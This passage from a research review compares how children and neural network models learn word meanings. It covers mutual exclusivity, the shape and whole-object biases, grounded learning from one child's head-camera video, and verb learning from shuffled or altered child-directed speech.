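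Oneață and colleagues rebuilt the model with newer components and trained it on English, French and Dutch, alone and in pairs. The models trained on one language chose the new object in 66% to 68% of tests. Adding a second language lowered the score in five of six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. The exception was the Dutch and French model, which scored 69.4% on French words, compared with 67.6% for the French-only model. These differences are mostly about as large as the variation between training runs. The researchers write that nine of their 18 statistical tests, which include larger and smaller models, show a significantly stronger bias in bilingual models. This contradicts their table and their conclusion, and is probably a slip. The bilingual effect in these models is small at best. The researchers suggest that a second language packs the familiar pictures more closely together,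 but they present this as a guess.

### Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which take both images and text, train on far more pictures and names than the small networks described so far. Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025), in *MEBench*, tested several from around 2024 on computer-generated rooms containing familiar toys and one invented shape. The question was "Where is the dax?", and the model had to mark the object's location. The score counts only scenes in which the model recognised the familiar objects:

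$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{known}}}{p_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{known}}},$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of answers that mark the new object and $p_{\text{known}}$ the share that mark a familiar one. A score of 1 is perfect, and −1 means that the model always chose a familiar object.

With one familiar object in the room, the best model, CogVLM, scored 0.47, meaning that about 74% of its answers that marked one of the two objects marked the new one. Gemini 2.0 scored −0.06 and the weakest model −0.11. With two familiar objects, CogVLM fell to 0.05 and the others to between −0.29 and −0.68. Much of this drop, which Thai and colleagues describe as sharp and attribute to a more difficult scene, comes from how the score is calculated. A model that guesses between two objects scores zero, but one that guesses among three marks a familiar object twice as often as the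 new one and scores −0.33. The average drop was 0.46, and a model that guessed in both cases would drop by about 0.33.

Training explains some of the differences between the models. CogVLM learned from data in which every phrase refers to something in the picture, and it always marked something. Gemini gave no location for the new object nearly 90% of the time, which Thai and colleagues attribute to training that discourages it from making things up. It is reasonable for a model not to point at a dax it has never heard of, but a child in the experiment is under some pressure to choose. All the models improved when the prompt first listed the objects, as in "a dog, a cat, and a dax". The list shows that the dax is neither the dog nor the cat, which the model would otherwise have to infer through mutual exclusivity.

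Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, came closer to Markman and Wachtel's test with only a familiar object. They showed five models a picture with an invented name, for example a chair called a "blomwich", and later asked for the best name for an altered version of the picture. All five models used the invented name least often for familiar objects, more often for hybrids such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and most often for completely new objects. Tür and colleagues note that this resembles children's resistance to a second name. But a model trained on countless examples of chairs called "chair" and shown only one called "blomwich" would answer "chair" because that name is so much more frequent, even without assuming that a chair can have only one name.

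### Are objects the missing ingredient?

Cacioli points out that every model that has shown mutual exclusivity had pictures or codes for words to refer to, and suggests that reference may be necessary for the bias. Cacioli also acknowledges that this rests on comparing different studies. Unlike Cacioli's, the models that showed the bias were also trained to match words with things instead of predicting the next word, and were tested on choosing between objects, which a text model can't do.

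Objects are clearly not sufficient for learning mutual exclusivity, since Gandhi and Lake's networks had them and learned the reverse. Among the networks that connect words to objects, the successful ones either made words compete for each object or were trained in a way that left new words and new objects close together. Whether objects are necessary is still open, because the text models have only been given a test that poorly matches the children's.

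One experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train copies of one network on one set of transcripts with coded objects, like the CHILDES recordings that Gulordava and colleagues used. Some copies would get each utterance with the objects that were present, and others would get the same objects shuffled among the utterances, which would remove any reliable link between objects and words. Half of each group would train with competition among words and half without. Researchers would then give all the networks the same test with a new word and a new object. Researchers have already trained a grounded model on video from one boy's head-mounted camera, and that video would allow a version of the experiment with real scenes.

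## The shape bias, and models that also see objects

A child who has worked out that "dax" names an unfamiliar toy still has to decide which other objects are daxes. English-speaking children mostly decide by shape. One explanation is that they learn this from the names they already know, and several teams have tested this idea on neural networks.

### What the test measures

In the usual version of the test, the child hears a name for an unfamiliar object, such as a blue arch made of yarn, and then chooses which of three other objects has the same name: an arch in another colour and material, something else that is blue, or something else made of yarn. A child who guessed at random would pick the arch a third of the time.

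The shapes are simple, and the second arch has exactly the same shape as the first. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the child therefore only needs to know that names depend on shape, and to ignore colour and material. She doesn't need to break a shape into parts or work out how the parts fit together.

On the learned account, a child gets the shape bias from her first words, most of which name solid things in categories whose members are similar in shape, according to *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration*. Children whose vocabularies differ from this pattern do not show the bias.

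*Beyond modeling abstractions* describes a study that followed children over time and found that their attention to shape grew along with the number of nouns they knew. Either change could have caused the other. Smith and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence, because learning shape-based names gave 17-month-olds both a shape bias and faster vocabulary growth.

Other psychologists, including Bloom, think that children care about what kind of thing an object is and use shape as a clue to its kind. Children in the United States do rely on shape more when the experimenter presents the object as a manufactured thing than when the experimenter presents it as an animal. *Beyond the Shape of Things* reports that infants can also learn to extend names by what objects do. It suggests that shape comes first because a child can see it at once, while an object's function only becomes clear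 when someone uses it. These findings are compatible with the learned account, since children could learn both that shape matters and when it matters.

### Other languages and the Tsimane'

If children learn the shape bias from the names they hear, it should vary with those names. Speakers of Mandarin, Japanese and Yucatec Maya do rely on shape less than English speakers, according to *The origins of the shape bias* by Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues. Researchers at first attributed this difference to grammar. English separates nouns that can be counted ("two cows") from nouns for substances ("mud", not "two muds"), and learning this distinction might teach children to treat objects and substances differently.

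Two findings count against this explanation. English and Mandarin speakers distinguish objects from substances in the same way when the task involves no words, and people who speak both languages show the shape bias when tested in English but not in Mandarin. The wording of the test sentence may therefore cause much of the difference. An English speaker can tell from "a dax" that the word names an object, while the Mandarin sentence leaves open whether it names the object or the substance.

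Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed that people's surroundings matter too. Cups and toothbrushes keep their shape while their colour and material vary, but colour and material can matter as much as shape for plants and rocks. Children who grow up among manufactured goods should therefore rely on shape more. The researchers compared people in the United States with the Tsimane', who farm in the Bolivian Amazon and have less contact with the market economy. Each participant saw one named object and made one choice. The table gives the percentage who chose each match, and a dash means the choice was not offered.

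| Participants | Number | Shape | Material | Colour | Unrelated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children | 30 | 60 | 33 | 7 | – |
| Tsimane' children | 37 | 32 | 43 | 24 | – |
| Tsimane' children | 42 | 29 | 64 | – | 7 |
| Tsimane' children | 30 | 33 | – | 57 | 10 |
| US adults | 144 | 69 | 28 | 3 | – |
| Tsimane' adults | 39 | 46 | 21 | 33 | – |
| Tsimane' adults | 41 | 41 | 29 | 27 | 2 |

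(The article gives 20.57% for shape in the third row, which leaves the row 8 points short of 100. Twelve of 42 children would be 28.57%, so this is probably a misprint.)

Few Tsimane' participants chose the unrelated object, so they seem to have understood the task. Their lack of a shape bias is less certain among adults. Across the two adult experiments, 35 of 80 people chose the shape match, more than expected by chance, although the researchers found no reliable preference in their statistical model. The US adults also saw photographs online, while the Tsimane' saw real objects, and photographs may make material less noticeable.

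The difference between the two groups of children is harder to explain away, and it fits the learned account. But the study did not measure the children's vocabularies. Tsimane' children may know fewer names for things alike in shape, see fewer such things, or hear adults talk about different things, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues say they can't separate these possibilities. Counting how many of the children's early nouns name things alike in shape would test the learned account more directly.

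### Networks that learn the bias from names

Researchers can control every name a network learns. In 2005 Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith trained a simple network on categories that reflected the make-up of a 30-month-old's noun vocabulary. It learned to extend names for solid things by shape and names for non-solid things by material, as children do. The result showed that a general learning rule can produce different expectations for different kinds of thing. But the objects were short strings of binary digits, and the network saw 100 examples of each of ten categories.

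Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, asked how few examples a network needs to learn the shape bias. In their first experiment, each object was a string of 60 binary digits, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. The network learned names that always followed shape, while colour and texture varied at random. They then gave the network an object whose shape, colour and texture were all new, along with three other objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. They counted the match that produced the most similar activity inside the network as its choice.

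The network chose the shape match 35% of the time before training and 80% of the time after three examples of each of four categories. A second network, given coloured pictures of polygons, reached 75% after six examples of each of eight categories. Smith and colleagues' toddlers reached 70% after learning names for two objects in each of four categories, so the networks needed only a few times as many examples.

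The networks did see each example far more often than the toddlers. Feinman and Lake showed the first network its 12 objects 200 times each, for 2,400 presentations. The polygon network saw its 48 pictures 400 times each, for 19,200 presentations. The toddlers, however, began with 17 months of experience of objects.

The networks learned a colour bias with even less training when objects were named by colour. Three examples of each of two categories were enough for a score of 73%. So their shape bias came from how objects were named. But Feinman and Lake had to make sure the networks started out neutral. An untrained network already favoured shape when the texture was painted onto the polygons, so they fed texture in through a separate channel.

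Feinman and Lake also checked whether the bias develops alongside vocabulary. Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Linda Smith had tested eight toddlers every three weeks and found that increases in a child's shape choices went with increases in the number of nouns the child knew, with an average correlation of 0.75. Feinman and Lake trained 20 networks on 36 names that followed shape, 12 that followed colour and 12 that followed texture, which roughly matches the mix in early vocabularies. For the networks, the corresponding correlation was 0.53.

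The networks therefore reproduce the pattern in children, though less strongly. Neither correlation shows that the bias speeds up learning, because a learner who gets better at shape-based names will improve on both measures. One could test whether it does by first training some networks on a few shape-based names and seeing whether they then learn other names faster than networks without this training. Smith and colleagues did the equivalent with toddlers.

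### Shape, colour and texture in pictures

In 2017 Ritter and colleagues looked for the shape bias in networks that had learned to label photographs. The training set, ImageNet, has about 1,200 labelled pictures in each of 1,000 categories, whereas children typically show the bias by the time they know 50 to 100 object names. One network matched new objects by shape rather than colour 68% of the time on pictures from psychologists' experiments, where guessing would give 50%, and 97% of the time on pictures of unusual objects from the web.

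Ritter and colleagues then compared 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies labelled photographs almost equally well, but their shape bias varied noticeably, averaging 63% with a standard deviation of 5 points on the psychologists' pictures.

Two years later Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported what looked like the opposite result. They made pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant", while people tended to answer "cat". In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), Tartaglini, Vong and Lake noted that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, whereas in experiments with children the material stops at the edge of the object.

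They therefore faded the background to white in steps. They also replaced the labelling task with the children's procedure, which requires a choice between a match in shape and a match in texture. With the full background, a standard ImageNet network chose shape only 2% of the time. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and several other networks chose shape 70% to 80% of the time. Much of the apparent texture bias came from the test pictures.

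One of the networks in that 70–80% range had learned only from head-camera video of a single child aged 6 to 32 months, without labels or words. This is some evidence against the learned account, since it suggests that looking at the world may be enough to make things of the same shape seem alike. But the test measured which pictures the network represented as similar, while the children's bias is about which things share a name. The network's experience may also have contributed little. An untrained network strongly favoured shape in the same experiment, and Tartaglini and colleagues did not test an untrained network of the same design as the one that learned from the child's video.

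Their last experiment used invented shapes and textures, which are closest to what children see. The preference for shape was weaker, and some networks favoured texture when the shapes were large. When the researchers placed the shapes at random positions, one kind of untrained network fell to chance, and networks trained on ImageNet labels or web captions relied on shape more than untrained ones did. This is better evidence that training can teach a network to use shape.

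### "A dax" and "a dax one"

Children also use grammar to decide when shape matters. In a 1992 experiment, three-year-olds who heard "this is a dax" tended to look for other things of the same shape. They relied on shape less often after "this is a dax one", where "dax" is an adjective, especially when the objects' colours stood out.

Gauthier, Levy and Tenenbaum (2018), in *Word learning and the acquisition of syntactic-semantic overhypotheses*, checked whether parents' speech could teach this. They took five sets of transcripts of speech to children aged 21 to 47 months and classified by hand the adjectives that came directly before nouns. In all five, these adjectives named colours far more often than shapes. (Words for size and judgement, like "big" and "nice", were more common still.)

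They then built a model that learns words from scenes. It receives a phrase such as "the purple cone" and the object the phrase refers to. If both words are new, the scene doesn't reveal which one means the colour. The model can use the words it already knows to guess:

$$P(\text{colour} \mid \text{before noun}) = \frac{P(\text{before noun} \mid \text{colour})}{P(\text{before noun} \mid \text{colour}) + P(\text{before noun} \mid \text{shape})}.$$

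Suppose that nine in ten of the colour words the model knows come before a noun, but only one in ten of the shape words do. A new word before a noun then has a 90% chance of naming a colour. After about ten examples, the model began to do better than a version without this step, and at best it picked the right object about 11 percentage points more often. The rule was easy to find because in every scene the word before the noun named a colour and the noun named a shape.

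The model needs scenes to learn from, and a language model trained only on transcripts has none. Researchers therefore can't test which of three objects it would call a dax, but they can use it to test whether the text contains cues to which nouns name things by shape. For instance, they could test whether the language model represents "spoon" and "ball" differently from "milk" and "sand", or treats an invented word differently after "a" and after "some".

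A model could separate "spoon" from "milk" in text just by using the fact that people say "a spoon" and "some milk". That wouldn't show that it had learned which nouns name things alike in shape, because people also say "a day" and "a toy", and toys come in many shapes. A better test would compare nouns that all follow "a", some naming things alike in shape and some not.

Describing the objects in words wouldn't make up for not seeing them. If a model reads that the dax is round and blue and must choose between something round and red and something square and blue, its answer depends on how people use words like "round" and "blue". Parents seldom put shape words before nouns. They say "the red ball" much more often than "the round ball", presumably because "ball" already tells the child the shape. A text-only learner could therefore easily conclude that colour matters more than shape for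 naming, even from the same speech that a child hears while looking at balls.

### Words for whole objects

It is similarly unclear whether word counts alone could teach children the whole-object bias, the assumption that new words name whole objects. Parents' speech to infants between 6 and 20 months old contains many common words for both objects and properties, but the two kinds rarely occur together. A child who hears "red" without "ball" while looking at a red ball could take "red" as the ball's name. Children who assume that new words name whole objects will be wrong about many common words, at least until they hear those words used for other things.

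Children may learn the bias better from the situations in which parents talk. Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001) asked adults to work out words from the situations in which parents had said them to infants. The adults did best with nouns, especially names for objects, and could tell fairly accurately when they had guessed right. A further experiment showed that favouring object names leads to more correct guesses. Snedeker and colleagues suggest that infants could learn the bias by noticing that guesses about objects tend to be right. However, the adults in the study already knew which kinds of word to expect.

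### One child's eyes and ears

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on real scenes and speech together. The recordings, all from one boy, had already been used for text-only models. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of his waking hours and provided 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

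The model, which they call CVCL, has two parts. A vision network turns a frame into a list of numbers, and a language network does the same for an utterance by averaging the lists for its words. Training pushes the lists for a frame and the utterance spoken at that moment closer together, and pushes mismatched frames and utterances apart. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give one half of the loss as

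$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\,v_i \cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,v_i \cdot u_j/\tau}},$$

where $v_i$ is the list for frame $i$, $u_i$ the list for its utterance, $N$ the number of pairs in the batch and $\tau$ a constant, here 0.07. Suppose a frame's similarity to its own utterance is 0.5, and its similarities to two others are 0.4 and 0.3. The formula then gives the right utterance a probability of 77%, and training pushes that figure up. The other half of the loss works the same way, except that frames compete for each utterance.

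To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "crib" and four frames from the boy's video, one of which showed a crib. The test covered 22 things that he often saw and heard about. A second test covered 64 words and used pictures from outside his life, each showing one object on a white background, as in many experiments with infants. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

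| Model | Frames from the boy's video | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CVCL trained on shuffled frames and utterances | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| CVCL with random, fixed visual features | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| A classifier trained on labelled frames | 81.6 | 90.7 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |

The shuffled version had the same frames and words, so its failure shows that CVCL depended on words being paired with frames of the things they name. Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled example is worth at least seven examples from natural speech. They conclude that a child can begin to link words to things with general learning mechanisms and without strong built-in constraints.

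The model did much worse on new pictures, although it still scored above chance on 58 of the 64 words. One likely reason is that some of the words were rare in the boy's recordings. "Pizza" and "kayak" came up only three times each. Another likely reason is that the vision network represents each frame as a whole. A crib in the boy's video appears with his bedroom around it, and several of the 22 categories, such as "kitchen", "sand" and "stairs", are places or surfaces that can fill a frame. The new pictures show objects on a white background, without those clues.

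The model does not assume that a word names a whole object, and it can make mistakes that a child with that assumption might avoid. The boy's parents mostly said "hand" while he was playing with sand, so the model linked "hand" to sand. Maps of which parts of each frame most influenced its choices often centred on the object for "ball" and "car" but sometimes missed it for "cat" and "paper".

### What the model was given

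The vision network was pre-trained on the boy's video before any training on words, and most of it stayed fixed afterwards. The pre-training used only his recordings; using labelled photographs from the web would have raised a serious objection. The pre-training also seems to have mattered little, because a version trained from scratch scored 58.3%.

The pairing helps the model more substantially. The researchers cut the video at each utterance and gave the model the matching frames, so it never had to identify which moment a remark was about. The frames also come from a camera on the boy's head, which tends to point at what he is attending to. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that his actions and attention support the model's success. The pairs are noisy, though, since parents often talk about things that aren't in view.

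The evaluations also cover little besides names for things and places. Words like "push" and "give" are probably hard to learn from still frames, and Vong and colleagues expect worse results for verbs and abstract words.

They did not test the model for the shape bias or mutual exclusivity, but suggest that such biases might emerge from training, or might improve learning if built in. One could test for the shape bias by showing the model a new object with a new name a few times, then having it choose between a shape match and a texture match like those of Tartaglini and colleagues. The shuffled version would be the natural control, since it had as much visual training but learned no names. The version trained from scratch would suit this test best, because in the main model words can change only the last layer of the vision network, so learning names can do little to make it attend to shape.

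### Later models

Vong and Lake repeated the work with all three children in the same collection of recordings. Speech-recognition software transcribed 266,000 utterances, including the children's own, from about 500 hours of video. On four-way choices among 41 categories, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43% for the three children. In the recordings of the child with the lowest score, the parents were often discussing something unrelated to what the camera showed. Training on about 3.5 times as much data from the first boy as in the 2024 study raised the score on the original 22 categories only slightly, from 61.6% to 63.2%, though the transcripts and the vision network had also changed.

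The 2025 study also addresses a concern about the original test, whose frames came from the same videos as the training data. A model trained on different videos of the boy scored 57.1%, almost the same as the 56.9% scored by a model trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos. The different videos still showed the same house and objects.

CVCL can match words to pictures but can't produce language. *BabyVLM* (2025) compared it with a text-generating model trained on the same child's video. CVCL did better on most of the tests, which mainly involved choosing between options. On a test of how words combine, the models trained on the child's data scored above chance when the context resembled their training data and below chance when it did not. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) found that a newer model could handle video from adults' head cameras to some degree, but generalised far less well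 than infants do.

Bowers (2025) objects that models trained this way learn too differently from children to support conclusions about children. One difference is that CVCL, like the text-only models, goes over its data many times. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) therefore trained a model in a single pass through the data, in the order the events happened, and found that it could still learn to link words to things. This removes that difference, but the model still learns passively from recordings.

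*Objects Before Words* (2026) comes closest to testing the whole-object bias. Its model, BabyMind, picks out candidate objects in each frame, follows them over a short stretch of video around the utterance, and then matches the utterance to them. On a version of the original test with 15 categories, it scored 2.6 points higher than CVCL. The small gain suggests that a learner can do nearly as well on this test without looking for objects first. But the test offers only four pictures to choose from, often of quite different scenes, so an object bias can't help much. BabyMind also made several other changes, including using a longer stretch of video for each utterance, so the gain can't be attributed to the object bias alone.

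## Learning what verbs mean from the sentences around them

Vong and colleagues expected their model, which learned from still frames of video, to have more trouble with verbs than with names for objects. A similar worry led Lila Gleitman to syntactic bootstrapping. Her 1990 paper, *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings*, begins with John Locke's idea that people teach children words by showing them a thing and repeating its name. She writes that this was still the dominant view three hundred years later.

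It is hard to teach a verb by showing what it describes. When John hands Mary a hat, one speaker may say that John gives it and another that Mary gets it. A parent who says "let's see if Granny's home" may be reaching for the phone, with nothing to look at. Here the sentence helps more than the scene. "See" comes before the clause "if Granny's home", where a verb like "push" could not, and this suggests that "see" has to do with finding something out.

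### What children and adults get from sentence structure

In *Children use syntax to learn verb meanings*, Naigles (1990) tested whether children use the sentence around a verb to work out its meaning. Two-year-olds who heard an invented verb with a subject and an object took it to mean that one character was acting on another. All the children had watched the same pair of actions, so only the sentence could have guided their choice.

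The experiment shows that two-year-olds can use sentence structure to choose between two meanings, but not how much structure helps with the verbs parents really use, compared with the other cues available to a child. Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998), in *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, tried to measure that with college students. Adults already have the concepts behind common words, so if they find verbs harder to identify than nouns, the reason must be the information they get, not the limits of a toddler's mind.

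In this study, adults watching silent videos identified far fewer verbs than nouns. For eight of the 24 verbs, including "know", "think" and "like", nobody ever guessed correctly. The most common final guess was wrong for 18 of the verbs. Extra clips sometimes misled people. They wrongly guessed "look" more often as the clips went on, presumably because someone is looking at something in almost any scene.

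Gillette and colleagues also asked other students how easily each word called up a mental picture. Almost all the nouns scored higher than almost all the verbs, and once the researchers took these scores into account, whether a word was a noun or a verb made no difference to how easily people identified it. The verbs were hard to identify because parents' most common verbs are hard to picture.

In the last experiment, the researchers gave six groups of 20 students different clues to the same 24 verbs.

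| Clues | Verbs identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Silent video | 7.7 |
| The nouns in each sentence, in alphabetical order | 16.5 |
| Video and nouns | 29 |
| The sentence, with every noun and verb turned into nonsense | 51.7 |
| The sentence, with only the missing verb turned into nonsense | 75 |
| That sentence and the video | 90.4 |

Students identified a smaller share of the verbs from video alone than the 15% in the first experiment, probably because the clips were much shorter and gave less context. Sentence structure helped most with the verbs that students had failed to identify from video. From structure alone, they identified verbs about the mind, such as "want" and "think", 90% of the time, and other verbs 40%.

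However, these students already knew English. Someone who reads "I gorp to flurg" can think of "want" because she has come across "I want to" thousands of times. A child learning "want" has no such memory and has to infer a meaning from the structure rather than recall a familiar word. So the experiment shows that sentence structure narrows down the verb for someone who already knows how English uses its verbs. Researchers can use a language model to find out how much a learner starting from nothing could learn from sentence structure.

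### Changing the text a model learns from

Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2026) used controlled rearing in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited*, the journal version of their 2025 preprint. They trained GPT-2 and a small RoBERTa on intact speech to children and on two altered versions of it.

| Version of the text | Example |
|---|---|
| Intact | you can eat your supper when it's cooked |
| Content words replaced | you can eat your one when it's built |
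| Word order shuffled | can when cooked eat it's your you supper |

In the second version, a program replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb except the main verb, choosing common words more often than rare ones to keep word frequencies about the same. A model trained on this text can learn that "eat" takes an object, but not that the object tends to be food. From the shuffled text, a model can learn that "eat" appears with "supper", but not which word comes first.

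All the models were then tested on verbs in intact sentences, with RoBERTa filling in missing verbs and GPT-2 judging minimal pairs. For the journal version, Zhu and colleagues limited both tests to sentences of more than ten words, because nearly any verb fits in a sentence like "___ it!" One test sentence for GPT-2 was "if you don't want a new mother you better be good", with "play", "push", "give", "stick" and "listen" as the alternatives to "want".

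Both designs did best when trained on the intact text, worse when the researchers had replaced words, and worst when they had shuffled them. Shuffling lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 9 percentage points for mental verbs and 6 for physical verbs (5 in the preprint). Zhu and colleagues see a parallel with Gillette's adults, who also relied on structure most for mental verbs.

The parallel is weaker for RoBERTa. The table shows the factor by which each change to the text reduced the odds of a right answer, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical analysis. A value of 2 means the odds fell by half.

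| Change to the training text | GPT-2, mental verbs | GPT-2, physical verbs | RoBERTa, mental verbs | RoBERTa, physical verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words replaced | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Word order shuffled | 6.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

Shuffling hurt performance the most for both types of verb in both models. In RoBERTa, it hurt mental verbs only slightly more than physical ones, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Replacing words hurt physical verbs more than mental ones in RoBERTa, but hurt mental verbs more in GPT-2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may need content words less for mental verbs because its input also includes the words after the verb.

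The comparison also uses only 19 verbs, six of them mental. The other 13 are classed as physical, following Gillette's division, but include "say", "call" and "find", which are physical only in a loose sense. The analysis treats the test sentences, but not the verbs, as a sample, so it gives little idea of whether other mental verbs would show the same pattern.

Zhu and colleagues also shuffled the text in a way that kept noun phrases such as "your supper" together. If models could learn verbs by counting the noun phrases in a sentence, as the youngest children may do, they should have learned verbs better from this text than from fully shuffled text. They learned about equally well from both. This is only weak evidence against counting, because most noun phrases in speech to children are probably single words, which would make the two kinds of shuffled text very similar. The researchers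 also point out that they tested the models only after training, while children may count noun phrases at first and then stop.

### Nouns as a control

Shuffling a whole sentence may remove more information than replacing a few words, in which case it would do more damage whether or not verbs depend on structure. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the experiment with nouns. For the replaced version, the program kept one noun in each sentence and swapped the other content words, which gave "you can say your supper when it's trapped". If shuffling hurt verbs more only because it removed more information, it should also hurt nouns more than replacing words does.

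In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues reported that replacing words hurt nouns more than shuffling did in both designs, the reverse of the pattern for verbs. In the journal version, nouns showed this reversal only in some cases. In others, shuffling still did more damage, though by a smaller margin than for verbs.

If shuffled text is the worse of the two for learning verbs but the better for learning nouns, the result is hard to explain by the amount of information removed. If shuffled text is worse for both, but by a smaller margin for nouns, the result still shows that nouns depend more than verbs do on which words appear nearby. But it leaves open whether shuffling does more damage overall, and whether verbs would depend on content words as much as on word order if the two changes were equally severe.

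### Speech to children, conversation and writing

Zhu and colleagues used only speech to children, so their experiment couldn't show whether such speech is unusual. You, Bickel and colleagues (2021) had already claimed that it is. In *Child-directed speech is optimized for syntax-free semantic inference*, they argued that a learner can work out some verb meanings from it without knowing any syntax.

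Guanghao You and colleagues trained Word2Vec, a simple program that represents each word by the words found near it, on about 3.2 million tokens each of speech to 14 English children, adult conversation and written English. They then tested whether it could separate 23 verbs that mean causing something, such as "break", from nine that don't. With speech to children, it did better than chance, and did best when it used only one word on each side of the verb. With the adult texts, it did better than chance only when the researchers added labels for parts of speech or grammatical relations. They attribute the difference to repetition in speech to children, where 77 of 974 uses of the verb "open" had a pronoun on both sides, as in "you open it".

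You and colleagues call the result free of syntax because Word2Vec ignores the order of the words within its window, but which words fall in the window depends on their order. The words beside "open" are usually its subject and object because English puts them there, and shuffling the sentence would give "open" different neighbours. The program did best with the narrowest window, which suggests that it was picking up the "someone opens something" pattern. That pattern is very close to the cue that Naigles's two-year-olds used.

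Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, tested the wider claim by applying Zhu's two changes to four kinds of text: speech to children, adult conversation (mostly video calls between strangers in 2020), the written part of the British National Corpus, and Wikipedia. They trained GPT-2 on ten million tokens of each and tested whether it chose the right verb in new sentences of the same kind, such as "sit" over "try" in "you can sit out here by me on the other stool".

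The model trained on intact speech to children chose correctly 92.9% of the time, and shuffling lowered this by 13 points. The table compares the four kinds of text.

| Training text | Average sentence length | Words changed by replacement | Fall in accuracy from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 4.6 | 10.3% | 13.0 points |
| Adult conversation | 9.3 | 11.3% | 12.5 points |
| British National Corpus, written | 20.4 | 24.2% | 16.2 points |
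| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 26.3% | 14.2 points |

Shuffling did more damage than replacement in every kind of text. It did about as much damage in adult conversation as in speech to children, and the small difference could have been chance. Padovani and colleagues conclude that conversation in general, not just speech to children, lets a model learn verbs with less help from word order.

The result counts against You and colleagues, but it doesn't refute them directly. They tested one distinction, between causing and not causing, while Padovani and colleagues tested the choice among hundreds of verbs. Padovani and colleagues also offer only modest support for their own conclusion about conversation, because the fall for Wikipedia was only 1.2 points larger than for speech to children. That difference is statistically reliable across training runs, but they used only one or two collections of each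 kind, so it could reflect those collections more than a general difference between speech and writing.

The method of shuffling may also have made speech to children look more resilient than it is. When someone shuffles a sentence at random, each of its $n$ words has a chance of $1/n$ of ending up where it started, so on average

$$n \times \frac{1}{n} = 1$$

word per sentence stays in place, however long the sentence is. In speech to children, that is about one word in 4.6, or 22% of the text. In adult conversation it is 11%, and in the written texts 5%. Zhu and colleagues used a procedure that moves every word, to avoid exactly this problem with short sentences. Padovani and colleagues wrote their own code and mention only random shuffling. If they allowed words to stay put, the models trained on speech to children kept the most word order, which would make the claim that such speech is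 specially suited to learning without syntax even weaker.

Speech to children may still have other advantages. *Child-Directed Speech Facilitates Semantic Role Learning* argues that it helps in learning who does what to whom in a sentence.

Padovani and colleagues also tested their models during training. After one pass through speech to children, the model chose the right verb almost 80% of the time but scored under 60% on matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, where guessing gives 50%. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the written texts. The researchers describe this as meaning coming before syntax, but they do not draw conclusions about causes.

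Syntax could help a model learn verbs even though the model learns verbs before it learns to match them to their subjects. This matching is only one part of syntax, and it gives little information about a verb's meaning. A model could easily learn that "want" often comes before "to" long before it learns to choose between "wants" and "want".

### What shuffling does to a model

Padovani's results make it harder to treat replacement and shuffling as equally large changes. In speech to children, replacement altered about one word in ten, because many of the sentences consist mostly of pronouns and other short words that the program leaves alone. Shuffling disturbs nearly every sentence. Replacement also did more damage as the share of words replaced grew. Shuffling still did more damage than replacement in Wikipedia, where replacement changed a quarter of the words, but that left most words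 unchanged.

Researchers could match shuffling and replacement by how much information each removes. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) measures the effect of altering a text by how much worse a model then predicts what comes next. Rearrangements that kept neighbouring words together made predictions only slightly worse, and more thorough shuffling had a larger effect. Researchers could measure the effect of replacement in the same way, then shuffle only enough sentences to worsen predictions by the same amount. If shuffling still harmed verb learning more, the amount of information removed would no longer be a plausible explanation.

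How much a learner loses when words are shuffled also depends on what it already knows. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling (2021)*, GPT-2 had to predict the next word without knowing the order of the words before it. The study concludes that an unordered collection of words carries almost as much information as the ordered text. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because this GPT-2 had already learned normal English and could judge which orders were likely. A reader who knows English can turn "can when cooked eat it's your you supper" back into a sentence in the same way, but a model trained only on shuffled text can't, because it has never seen the normal order.

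That creates another problem, because all the models were tested on sentences in normal word order. This order was unfamiliar to models trained on shuffled text, but not to models trained on text with replaced words. Some of the fall in accuracy after shuffling may therefore come from the unfamiliar order and not from a failure to learn the verbs. Such effects can be large. Padovani and colleagues found that their models did well only when the test sentences came from the same kind of text as the training data.

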